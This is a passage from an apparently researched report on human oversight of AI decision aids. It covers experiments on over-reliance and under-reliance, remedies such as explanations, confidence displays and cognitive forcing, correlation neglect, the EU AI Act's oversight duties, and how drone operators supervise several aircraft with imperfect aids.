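| AI advice, no money at stake | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39.3% | 27.1% | 33.6% |
| AI advice, money at stake | 7.1% | 14.3% | 78.6% |

With no money at stake, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 53 percentage points. About 33 of these points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. This report doesn't count that as over-reliance, because they had no right answer to give up, but it matters wherever a person could say "I don't know" and ask somebody else. The remaining 20 points came from questions that people would have answered correctly without the AI, which does count as over-reliance. The study didn't record participants' first answers, so it isn't clear whether they abandoned answers they already had or never tried to think of one.

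Letting people choose whether to consult the AI made little difference. In the preceding experiment, they had to request each AI answer. Without money at stake, they requested it for an average of 5.3 of the six questions, which put them in much the same position as people who get advice automatically. They declined to answer 2 percent of the questions, compared with 32 percent for people without AI.

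In the three experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. Two of the 18 stored replies appear to be right by Marcoccia and colleagues' list of acceptable answers, or one if "white with dark blue trim" doesn't count as white. Someone who copied every reply would have scored between 6 and 11 percent, so the participants' 9.2 percent is about what we would expect if nearly all of them had done that.

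People with AI were also much more confident. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, they rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues' abstract describes confidence as having "nearly doubled", which is true of people with money at stake (37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it), but without stakes it was about two and a half times as high. Because people with AI were right only about a third as often, a supervisor who used confidence to decide which answers to check would check the wrong ones.

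### What money changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that having an AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In the first, money had no clear effect on declining. In the other two, people with AI declined more often when money was at stake, but still far less often than people without AI.

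The effect on accuracy was more consistent. In the last experiment, money doubled the share of right answers among people with AI, from 7 to 14 percent, and made no difference to people without it. When advice was optional, people asked for it less often if money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI makes people less willing, not less able, to use their own judgement. The result supports this for some participants, but the researchers did not record whether people who overrode the AI had looked up the answer elsewhere.

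Most people kept following the AI even though it cost them money. At the rates in the table, the average person would have lost about 39 cents over six questions with AI, and about 4 cents without it. The loss with AI was large compared with the basic pay for the task, which was 30 pence (UK). But participants may not have realised they were losing money, since they apparently did not find out after each question whether they had been right.

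### Was it unreasonable to follow the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation because the AI was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above one half, so someone who expected the AI to be right two times in three would have been sensible to copy it.

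That expectation would have been reasonable for a better model. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed to identify the vehicle that a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy, but they often answered the other questions correctly. The experiment shows what people do with an AI that is much worse than they have reason to expect, which is one form of degraded support, but not whether they would follow an AI they knew to be this bad.

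The answers people gave when they had nothing to gain by being right are also hard to interpret, because Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank replies and random typing as declining to answer. A bored participant without AI may leave a box empty, while one with AI can fill it by copying. This would lower the count of "I don't know" even if people judged their own knowledge the same way. However, boredom is a poor explanation for the rise in confidence. It should also matter less when wrong answers cost money, but the count fell about as much in that case.

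Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people a better chance to catch the AI's mistakes, because anyone could check its answers with simple arithmetic, which isn't possible for the colour of a turtle. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

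Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the AI right on some puzzles and wrong on others, and let participants decide whether to consult it, which they did on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the AI raised confidence even after it had made errors. People who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed effortful thinking less were more likely to follow its answers.

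In the later experiments, the pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for right answers and given feedback on each puzzle. Its persistence despite the feedback suggests that people's ignorance of the AI's errors doesn't fully explain it.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from handing a well-defined task to a tool such as a calculator. The changes in accuracy show that the AI influenced people but do not by themselves show how little they thought, because a person who carefully gives some weight to a usually reliable adviser will also do better when the adviser is right and worse when it is wrong.

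The two effects also give a rough estimate of how accurate the AI must be to help. If their sizes don't depend on the AI's accuracy, the gains and losses balance when it is right 37.5 percent of the time, because 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. An AI that was right more often than this would raise people's average score on these puzzles. Marcoccia and colleagues' AI was right far less often, and their study could not measure the benefit of good advice because participants received almost none.

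Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, paid participants according to their decisions and found that people followed the AI even when its advice conflicted with the available information about the situation and with their own assessment. This is closer to over-reliance than the film questions are, since participants had grounds for rejecting the advice. Their choices often harmed third parties as well as themselves. Having people bear the consequences of their own mistakes, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, therefore only partly tests situations in which much of the harm falls on someone else, such as a patient or a job applicant.

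### From planted errors to ordinary use

An experiment with planted errors can estimate how often people catch the AI's mistakes, but not how many mistakes will get through in practice, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. The inexperienced mammogram readers gave a wrong rating in about 80 percent of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. When three suggestions in ten are wrong, that means 24 errors per 100 mammograms. If only one in 20 were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, there would be four.

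People might behave differently when errors are rare. Those who meet an error in every third case have more reason to become suspicious than those who meet one a month, and older research on vigilance suggests that rare events are easy to miss. Studies that plant frequent errors may therefore overstate how often an AI leads people to make mistakes, while understating how readily they accept each error.

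Not telling participants about the wrong advice probably made them follow more of it. That cannot fully explain their reliance, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could give wrong instructions and still followed 65 percent of the wrong ones. With only six film questions, people also had no chance to learn where the AI failed, unlike the trivia players.

It is harder to judge how convincing the planted errors are. Errors written by a researcher may be cruder than a real system's mistakes, in which case people may catch too many, or more convincing, if the researcher designed them to mislead an expert. Marcoccia and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a real model's answers, which contained the confident detail that makes invented facts persuasive. But they had picked questions on which that model was likely to fail, and some of its answers should have made anyone who knew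 the film suspicious. One named Monica Bellucci as the actress who played Monica, but Paola Cortellesi played the role.

Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones because people and machines tend to misjudge the same things. The false alarms in the aneurysm study included a small funnel-shaped widening where one artery branches off another, which is harmless but can look like an aneurysm. A false alarm planted at random on an easy scan would mark a spot with no such resemblance.

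Long experiments may also cause some of the over-reliance they measure. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, point out that participants usually make many decisions in a row, which could make them more complacent than they would be in many real situations. This may apply to radiologists who rate 50 mammograms, though their ordinary work is repetitive too. It cannot explain much of the over-reliance in an experiment with six questions.

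Doctors also accept wrong computer advice in practice, though perhaps less often than in the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. In the laboratory, even the most experienced mammogram readers misjudged more than half of the images that came with deliberately wrong advice. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but clinicians who doubt an electrocardiogram can examine the patient or repeat the recording, while participants in these experiments usually had to decide from what was on the screen.

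## Attempts to make reliance follow accuracy

Designers have tried several ways to help people follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They explain the AI's answers, display its confidence, make people think before they see its advice, or tell them afterwards whether it was right. Whether these methods work depends partly on what they are compared with, so this section starts with how well people and AI usually do together.

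### The benchmark

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
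|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

An AI usually helped people, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two alone, so on average there was no complementarity. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as text or images. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation tasks, so the gain in creation tasks may be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

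The last two rows matter more for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a 73 percent accurate AI for different tasks. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people scored 55 percent alone, where guessing gives 50, and 69 percent with the AI, which is less than the AI scored by itself. When classifying birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. That makes sense, since someone who can't spot a fake review has little basis for deciding whether the AI has spotted one.

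Comparing a team with the better of the person and the AI is a hard test for the team. The researchers knew both scores, but an employer choosing between a person and a machine may not know beforehand which is better. Picking the higher of two measured scores also favours whichever side was lucky. This bias could explain part of a small average loss like −0.23, but probably not the loss of −0.54 where the AI was better.

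### Too much reliance or too little

When a team scores below its AI, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the good AI did, its overrides lower its score overall. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reviews such results from radiology, baggage screening and face matching. It argues that rejecting right advice has become a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice, now that many systems outperform their users. However, the article doesn't count the two kinds of error, and which is the bigger problem depends on how they are counted.

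In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants who got the plainest form of advice rejected 32.2 percent of the right recommendations and accepted 56.2 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, they would reject right advice about 24 times in 100 decisions and accept wrong advice about 14 times. Rejecting right advice was the more common mistake because the AI was usually right, even though participants were more likely to make a mistake when its advice was wrong. As AI gets more accurate, under-reliance will tend to become more common because there is more right advice to reject.

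Expertise may add to under-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors in three of the four conditions with AI suggestions made more errors than lay participants on questions the AI got right. The researchers call these errors under-reliance, but they use the same label for errors by participants who saw no suggestions, so some of the tutors' errors may be unrelated to how they treated the advice.

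A remedy can make people follow the AI more or less across the board, or it can improve their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong. One measure of discrimination is the share of right advice that people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. If a warning lowers both shares by ten points, discrimination has not improved. With two possible answers and an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, that warning would lower the team's accuracy by five points, because in 100 decisions people would reject 7.5 more right recommendations and only 2.5 more wrong ones. Equal drops raise accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than half the time.

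### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people spot bad advice, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI's advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations whether or not they were right.

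In the newer experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants with the richest form of advice followed 77.4 percent of the right recommendations, up from 67.8 percent, but overrode only 35.4 percent of the wrong ones, down from 43.8 percent. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and the gap between the two rates barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Their accuracy rose from about 62 to 67 percent because the AI was usually right, but they would have scored 75 percent by following it every time.

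Having a language model write an analysis of each case does not seem to help much either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding these analyses to the AI's advice did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether participants saw the analyses one after another or all at once.

These results fit the wider literature. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but that the explanations added little beyond the advice itself. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small benefit may be overstated.

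In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard to solve and the explanation easy to check, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. The benefit was weaker when explanations were harder to check, and a larger reward for being right reduced over-reliance.

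This is the same trade-off as in Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiter, who checks a candidate only when the likely error is worth the effort. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check, because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall. Drawing the route should also help people tell right advice from wrong, rather than just make them wary, because they can confirm a right route as easily as they can reject a wrong one. But few decisions at work can be checked this way. A recruiter can't verify from an application that the candidate will be good at the job, even with a list of the features that affected the algorithm's recommendation.

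An explanation can still help if it points to something the reader can verify. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues found that players abandoned a wrong answer 12 percent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Players also gave weight to features such as quotations, which did not predict whether the AI was right, although coherent reasoning did.

### Displayed confidence

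In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw how confident the AI was in each prediction relied on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as calibrated reliance requires. However, their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers concluded that people also need knowledge the AI lacks in order to correct its doubtful predictions.

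When a person relies on an AI only where it is confident, the team's accuracy still depends on how well she judges the remaining cases. Suppose an AI reports high confidence on 60 of 100 cases and is right on 95 percent of them. It is right on 57.5 percent of the other 40, which makes it 80 percent accurate overall. A person follows the AI on the first group and uses her own judgement on the second. If she is right on 75 percent of the second group, the team is 87 percent accurate. If she is right on 55 percent, the team is 79 percent accurate, slightly worse than the AI alone.

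The confidence display also has to be informative. The trivia agents' stated confidence was nearly useless when players and the AI disagreed, which was when players needed it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that displayed confidence and those that did not. This could be because some displays carried little information and some users had nothing to add. A well-calibrated display seems to be one of the better ways tried so far to make people's reliance vary with the accuracy of the advice, but it improves the final decision only when the person is better than the AI on the cases the display marks as doubtful.

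### Making people think first

Other designers accept that people often won't examine advice unless made to. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 participants, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals. One design had participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request. Other participants got ordinary advice with explanations.

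The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explained advice, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a serious drawback for a company that lets its staff choose or switch off their tools. The designs also mainly helped people who like effortful thinking, who may have needed the help least, judging by Shaw and Nave's experiments.

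The drop in over-reliance does not show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, since a forcing step could also make them reject more right advice. Answering first lets people compare the advice with their own answer, but it also gives them an answer to defend. In a data set described below, everyone answered before seeing a strong AI's advice, then followed it less often than they should have. That analysis had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so it is unclear how much answering first contributed.

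Another approach is to tell people when to think without telling them what to decide. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, play full games with and without help from an AI. In some games the AI showed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only flagged the moment as critical. Showing the move helped more at that point, but players made more mistakes on the moves that followed. Flagging improved play on those later moves too, and it gave expert players over 70 percent of the benefit of being shown the move. Because the chess AI was almost always right, the experiment can't show whether flags help people catch the AI's errors. It does suggest that a flag alone suits someone who knows the job, while a novice often needs the answer.

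Designers could also vary the kind of help by person and by case. Researchers at Harvard's engineering school tested recommendations that adapt to the user through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its choices. The school reports that this led to more accurate decisions in a study with more than 1,000 people. That doesn't by itself show that people judged the advice better, because a program can also make decisions more accurate by choosing well when to give people the answer.

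### Training and feedback

People can hardly learn when to doubt an AI if they never find out when it was wrong, and most experiments give participants no such feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 74 papers from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on results. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

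Feedback seemed to matter most when people were given explanations. With explanations but no feedback, the team did worse than the better of person and AI (g = −0.31, with a 95 percent credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11). With both, the estimate was +0.30, but it came from only 24 comparisons and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help once people can learn which kinds accompany right answers. This would also explain why Bansal and colleagues' participants could not use explanations to reject wrong advice, but it remains a hypothesis. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

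It is also unclear whether people learn to pick out an AI's errors or only that it is good on average. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Either kind of learning could explain this. The trivia teams offer weak evidence of broader learning, as their share of wrong answers on the questions they discussed fell from 28 to 18 percent over the tournament. But each round had its own theme, so the later questions may have suited them better.

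Feedback has limits even when it helps. Shaw and Nave's participants still followed wrong AI answers when they got feedback on each puzzle. In many jobs, people also learn late or never whether a decision was right. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have, so a loan officer can't tell which rejections were mistakes. Training people on past cases with known answers would avoid the late or missing results, as long as the AI's errors in those cases resemble its current ones.

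Warnings are easier to give than feedback. Students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions after a short explanation of automation bias, but they had reliable gauges to check the instructions against. A warning may not help people without such gauges judge which advice to doubt.

### When agreement is not confirmation

All these remedies concern what people do when they disagree with the AI, but agreement can mislead them too. When a person and an AI share the same evidence, they tend to make the same errors. Treating the AI's agreement as independent confirmation in such cases is called correlation neglect.

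Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow, and puts the chance of disease at 80 percent. An AI that has looked at the same shadow, and at nothing else, also gives 80 percent. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 80 percent. If she treats the AI's opinion as independent, she multiplies her odds of four to one by the AI's four to one and gets sixteen to one, or 94 percent. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a version of this mistake.

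When a person and an AI agree, their answer is less likely to be right if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose a person is right in 75 of 100 choices between two options, and an AI is right in 80. If their errors are independent, they agree in 65 cases and are right in 60 of those, or 92 percent. If 15 of the AI's 20 errors fall on cases the person also gets wrong, they agree more often, in 85 cases, but are right in only 70 of those, or 82 percent.

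Some of the trivia players seem to have made this mistake. Gor and colleagues found that under-reliance was 64.5 percent when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI agents repeated it, compared with 3.9 percent overall. Strong teams were particularly prone to it. The players evidently gave the agent's agreement too much weight, though some weight may have been justified.

A group at MIT and Northwestern University has worked out when such double-counting makes a person worse off than she would be without the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of an AI as the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. The same researchers developed the idea further and tested it on data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect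 and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which MIT announced in November 2026.

In the second paper's model, person and AI each see some pieces of evidence from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If she neglects it, she adds up the two sets of evidence as

total = her evidence + β × the AI's evidence,

where evidence is measured in log odds and β is her trust in the AI. A β of 1 means that she takes the AI's evidence at face value. Kong and colleagues prove that a weak AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. At full trust, that means more than half of the AI's evidence must be old news to her. Lower trust protects her, because she then gives less weight to what she is counting twice. As the AI gets stronger, it first adds enough new information to help her and eventually outperforms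 the team.

The possible harm to accuracy is small, however. By the formula, a person with a β of 1 can lose at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. If she gives the AI twice the weight its evidence deserves, she can lose at most about 3.5 points. Double-counting distorts her confidence more than her accuracy, as with the radiologist whose confidence rose from 80 to 94 percent without her learning anything. That matters if she orders fewer further tests when she feels sure.

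Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw a response from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

| AI | Workers with the AI | AI alone |
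|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Workers scored 61.2 percent on their own and 82.4 percent with help from one of two AIs, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it warranted (β = 0.285). They could still follow the AI often, because at that weight, advice with a 99 percent chance of being right outweighs the opinion of a worker who is less than about 79 percent sure of her own answer. With GPT-4o, workers switched in 70 percent of disagreements, whereas a rule that picked the likelier answer would have switched in 92 percent.

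Kong and colleagues found no evidence that double-counting harmed these workers. They estimated an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. With trust as low as 0.285, the overlap would have to exceed 0.86 before an AI could make a worker less accurate than she was alone. They could rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but they could not tell how well workers allowed for it. The problem they measured was that workers relied too little on a strong AI.

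Kong and colleagues replaced workers' final choices with those of a statistical rule, without changing any worker's trust. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama, the weaker AI. The rule used only the worker's confidence and how often the AI got that question right. Workers had also read Llama's answers and apparently noticed some of the bad ones, so they already had some of the ability to tell good advice from bad that most of the remedies try to create. News reports such as Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) overstated the result by saying that adjusting trust raised the team's performance by 2.6 points.

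If agreement between a user and an AI is better evidence when the two make different errors, developers could train the AI on cases its users tend to get wrong. Making the AI bigger may not make its errors differ more from the user's. In the model, an AI that samples more evidence from the same pool still overlaps with its user to the same degree on average.

Another option is to stop asking the person to weigh the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the person's and the AI's judgements separately and combining them by a formula, and reports that this makes decisions more accurate than giving advice does. Berger and colleagues also describe gains from such statistical combination as well documented. Because the person judges without seeing the AI's answer, they cannot anchor on it or take its agreement as confirmation. However, a formula can't correct an error that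 both of them make, and it leaves nobody able to overrule the result, although the law sometimes requires that someone can.

### What European law asks of the overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for filtering job applications and deciding who gets credit. Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

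The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model remains responsible for making the finished tool comply (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*).

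These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that having a human overseer makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

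The experiments support much of this objection. People who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to tell which recommendation is wrong, and even Skitka's best-trained students followed many wrong instructions. A legal duty could also increase under-reliance. In-Mind suggests that a person responsible for a decision wants to contribute something to it, so approving the AI's answer every time feels wrong to her even when it would give the best results.

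A defender of the Act can reply that Article 14 relies on more than awareness, and that the overseer is not the only safeguard because other articles require providers to manage risks and make their systems accurate. Oversight can also do more than catch individual errors, such as letting someone shut down a system that has clearly failed or giving a rejected applicant a person to complain to. And since the law requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, telling users to be careful isn't enough. People's ability to oversee a system depends partly on its design, as they caught more errors when they could see the conditions in which the AI failed or easily check its answer.

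This reply convincingly defends the law's aims, but it leaves providers with a hard task, because they have to know the conditions in which a tool fails before they can show them to recruiters. Punzi and colleagues point out that a firm building on someone else's closed model may not get the technical information it needs, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the tool. The firm could still measure how well oversight works before selling the tool, by planting known errors in test applications and comparing how recruiters treat right and wrong recommendations. Article 14 does not specify what share of the errors recruiters would have to catch.

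## One operator supervising several drones with imperfect aids

Planting known errors in test applications would show how well a recruiter oversees one tool, but not how well she would oversee four at once. Military researchers have studied supervision of several machines for more than two decades, because armed forces want one person to control several drones (uncrewed aircraft). In a simulator, they can vary the number of drones and the quality of the operator's aid separately, but few have varied both in the same experiment. The clearest result concerns operators' trust rather than mission success.

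### One, two or four aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had participants attack targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft, in an experiment described in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010). Participants worked either manually or with a decision aid under one of two arrangements. In management by consent, the aid proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. In management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it, as Patriot did in automatic mode. The aid was either always right or right 95 percent of the time.

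Management by consent gave the best results overall. Participants using it destroyed more targets per missile, and their aircraft survived best. They were also most aware of the situation under management by consent and least aware under management by exception. As the number of aircraft rose, awareness fell in all three conditions, most steeply under manual control.

When the aid was always right, trust in the system rose with the number of aircraft under both consent and manual control. When it was right 95 percent of the time, trust fell as the number rose, under both consent and exception. For targets destroyed and damage taken, however, Chen and colleagues report only the overall advantage of consent. They do not indicate that a 5 percent error rate did more harm on these measures with four aircraft than with one. People may follow an aid they distrust, so the fall in trust does not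 show that operators used the aid differently.

Trust may have fallen because operators with more aircraft saw more mistakes. If the aid makes ten proposals per aircraft, an operator with one aircraft has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one error, and an operator with four has an 87 percent chance, even though the aid is equally good in both cases. This would also explain why trust in a perfect aid rose, since more aircraft meant more correct proposals. It would not explain why trust rose under manual control.

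With the imperfect aid, participants also found the work harder under consent than under exception, because they took time to double-check the aid's proposals. However, they performed less accurately under exception.

A second experiment by the same group, in 2004, gave operators two or four aircraft and an aid that proposed new routes and identified targets. Operators did not perform significantly better under consent than under exception, but they hardly used the aid under either arrangement, so the comparison is little evidence of which is better. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, cite both experiments as evidence that consent is superior, but on Chen and colleagues' account, only the first supports that claim.

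### False alarms and misses

One flight study in the analysis by Rein and colleagues showed that false alarms and misses can do different amounts of harm even when two aids are equally reliable. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses that these mistakes affect. Compliance is acting on an alert. Reliance, in the narrow sense used in this research, is assuming that all is well while the aid is silent.

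Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse suggests that false alarms should reduce an operator's compliance with alarms. Misses should make her less willing to rely on the absence of an alarm, because once she has learned that the aid misses faults, she will watch the gauges herself. That takes attention she needs for other work, so misses may hurt her performance on a task the aid doesn't support.

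In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked during simulated drone flights. The pilots had to handle system faults and watch the ground for targets. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60 percent of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. According to Chen and colleagues, frequent false alarms made pilots worse at handling system faults, while frequent misses mainly harmed their other tasks.

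Dixon and Wickens ran two further experiments for *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, in which participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, false alarms affected compliance and misses affected reliance, and the two effects were fairly independent.

Later results complicate this. Dixon and colleagues (2007) found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed performance on other tasks at least as much as misses did. They suggested that operators who had heard too many false alarms lost trust in the whole system. But Lees and Lee (2007) found that alarms increased both trust and compliance when they were legitimate but circumstances made a response unnecessary. Presumably, an operator can learn something about how the system works from an alarm she understands,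 even if she does not have to act on it.

Both misses and false alarms could become a bigger problem with more aircraft. An operator who no longer trusts the aid to report every fault might glance at each aircraft's gauges for two seconds every 30 seconds. This would take 7 percent of her time with one aircraft, 27 percent with four and 53 percent with eight. False alarms may take less time. If each aircraft produces three an hour and she needs 20 seconds to dismiss each one, false alarms from four aircraft would take 7 percent of her time. But she would hear 12 an hour instead of three, and might start to ignore alarms from all four aircraft.

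Levinthal and Wickens (2006) came close to testing this by giving operators two or four aircraft and an imperfect aid for detecting targets. One version of the aid was right 90 percent of the time. The other two were right 60 percent of the time, but one gave three times as many false alarms as misses and the other gave three times as many misses as false alarms. Operators whose aid often missed targets complied more with its alerts and relied less on its silence, while those whose aid often gave false alarms did the opposite, as Meyer's account predicts. Operators with frequent false alarms also responded more slowly than those with either other version, so Levinthal and Wickens judged false alarms more disruptive than misses. In their review of the experiment, Chen and colleagues do not report whether a poor aid did more harm with four aircraft than with two.

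In *Effects of unreliable automation and individual differences on supervisory control* (2011), Chen, Barnes and Caitlin Kenny asked people to manage four ground robots with the help of RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinated the robots and changed their routes. They varied the kind of error in RoboLeader's recommendations but not the number of robots, so the study cannot show whether these errors do more harm when there are more robots. Participants' attentional control, their ability to focus and shift attention, affected how well they handled several tasks, especially communicating and watching gauges. Chen and Barnes returned to imperfect aids in *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012).

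Attentional control may also determine which kind of error does more harm. In an experiment by Chen and Terrence (2009), people who rated their attentional control as high suffered more from false alarms, because they stopped using the aid. Those who rated it as low suffered more from misses, because they relied too much on the aid. If this holds generally, no single alarm setting will suit every operator.

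### How many vehicles one person can handle

Engineers have a simple formula for the number of vehicles one person can supervise, which they call fan-out. It starts from two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. While one vehicle is working unattended, she can attend to others, and their number is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the original vehicle gives

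fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others in the meantime, for a total of five. If software errors halve the neglect time to 60 seconds, she can supervise only three. Errors may also take longer to resolve than routine requests. If the interaction time rises to 45 seconds, the formula gives 2.3, so she can fully supervise only two.

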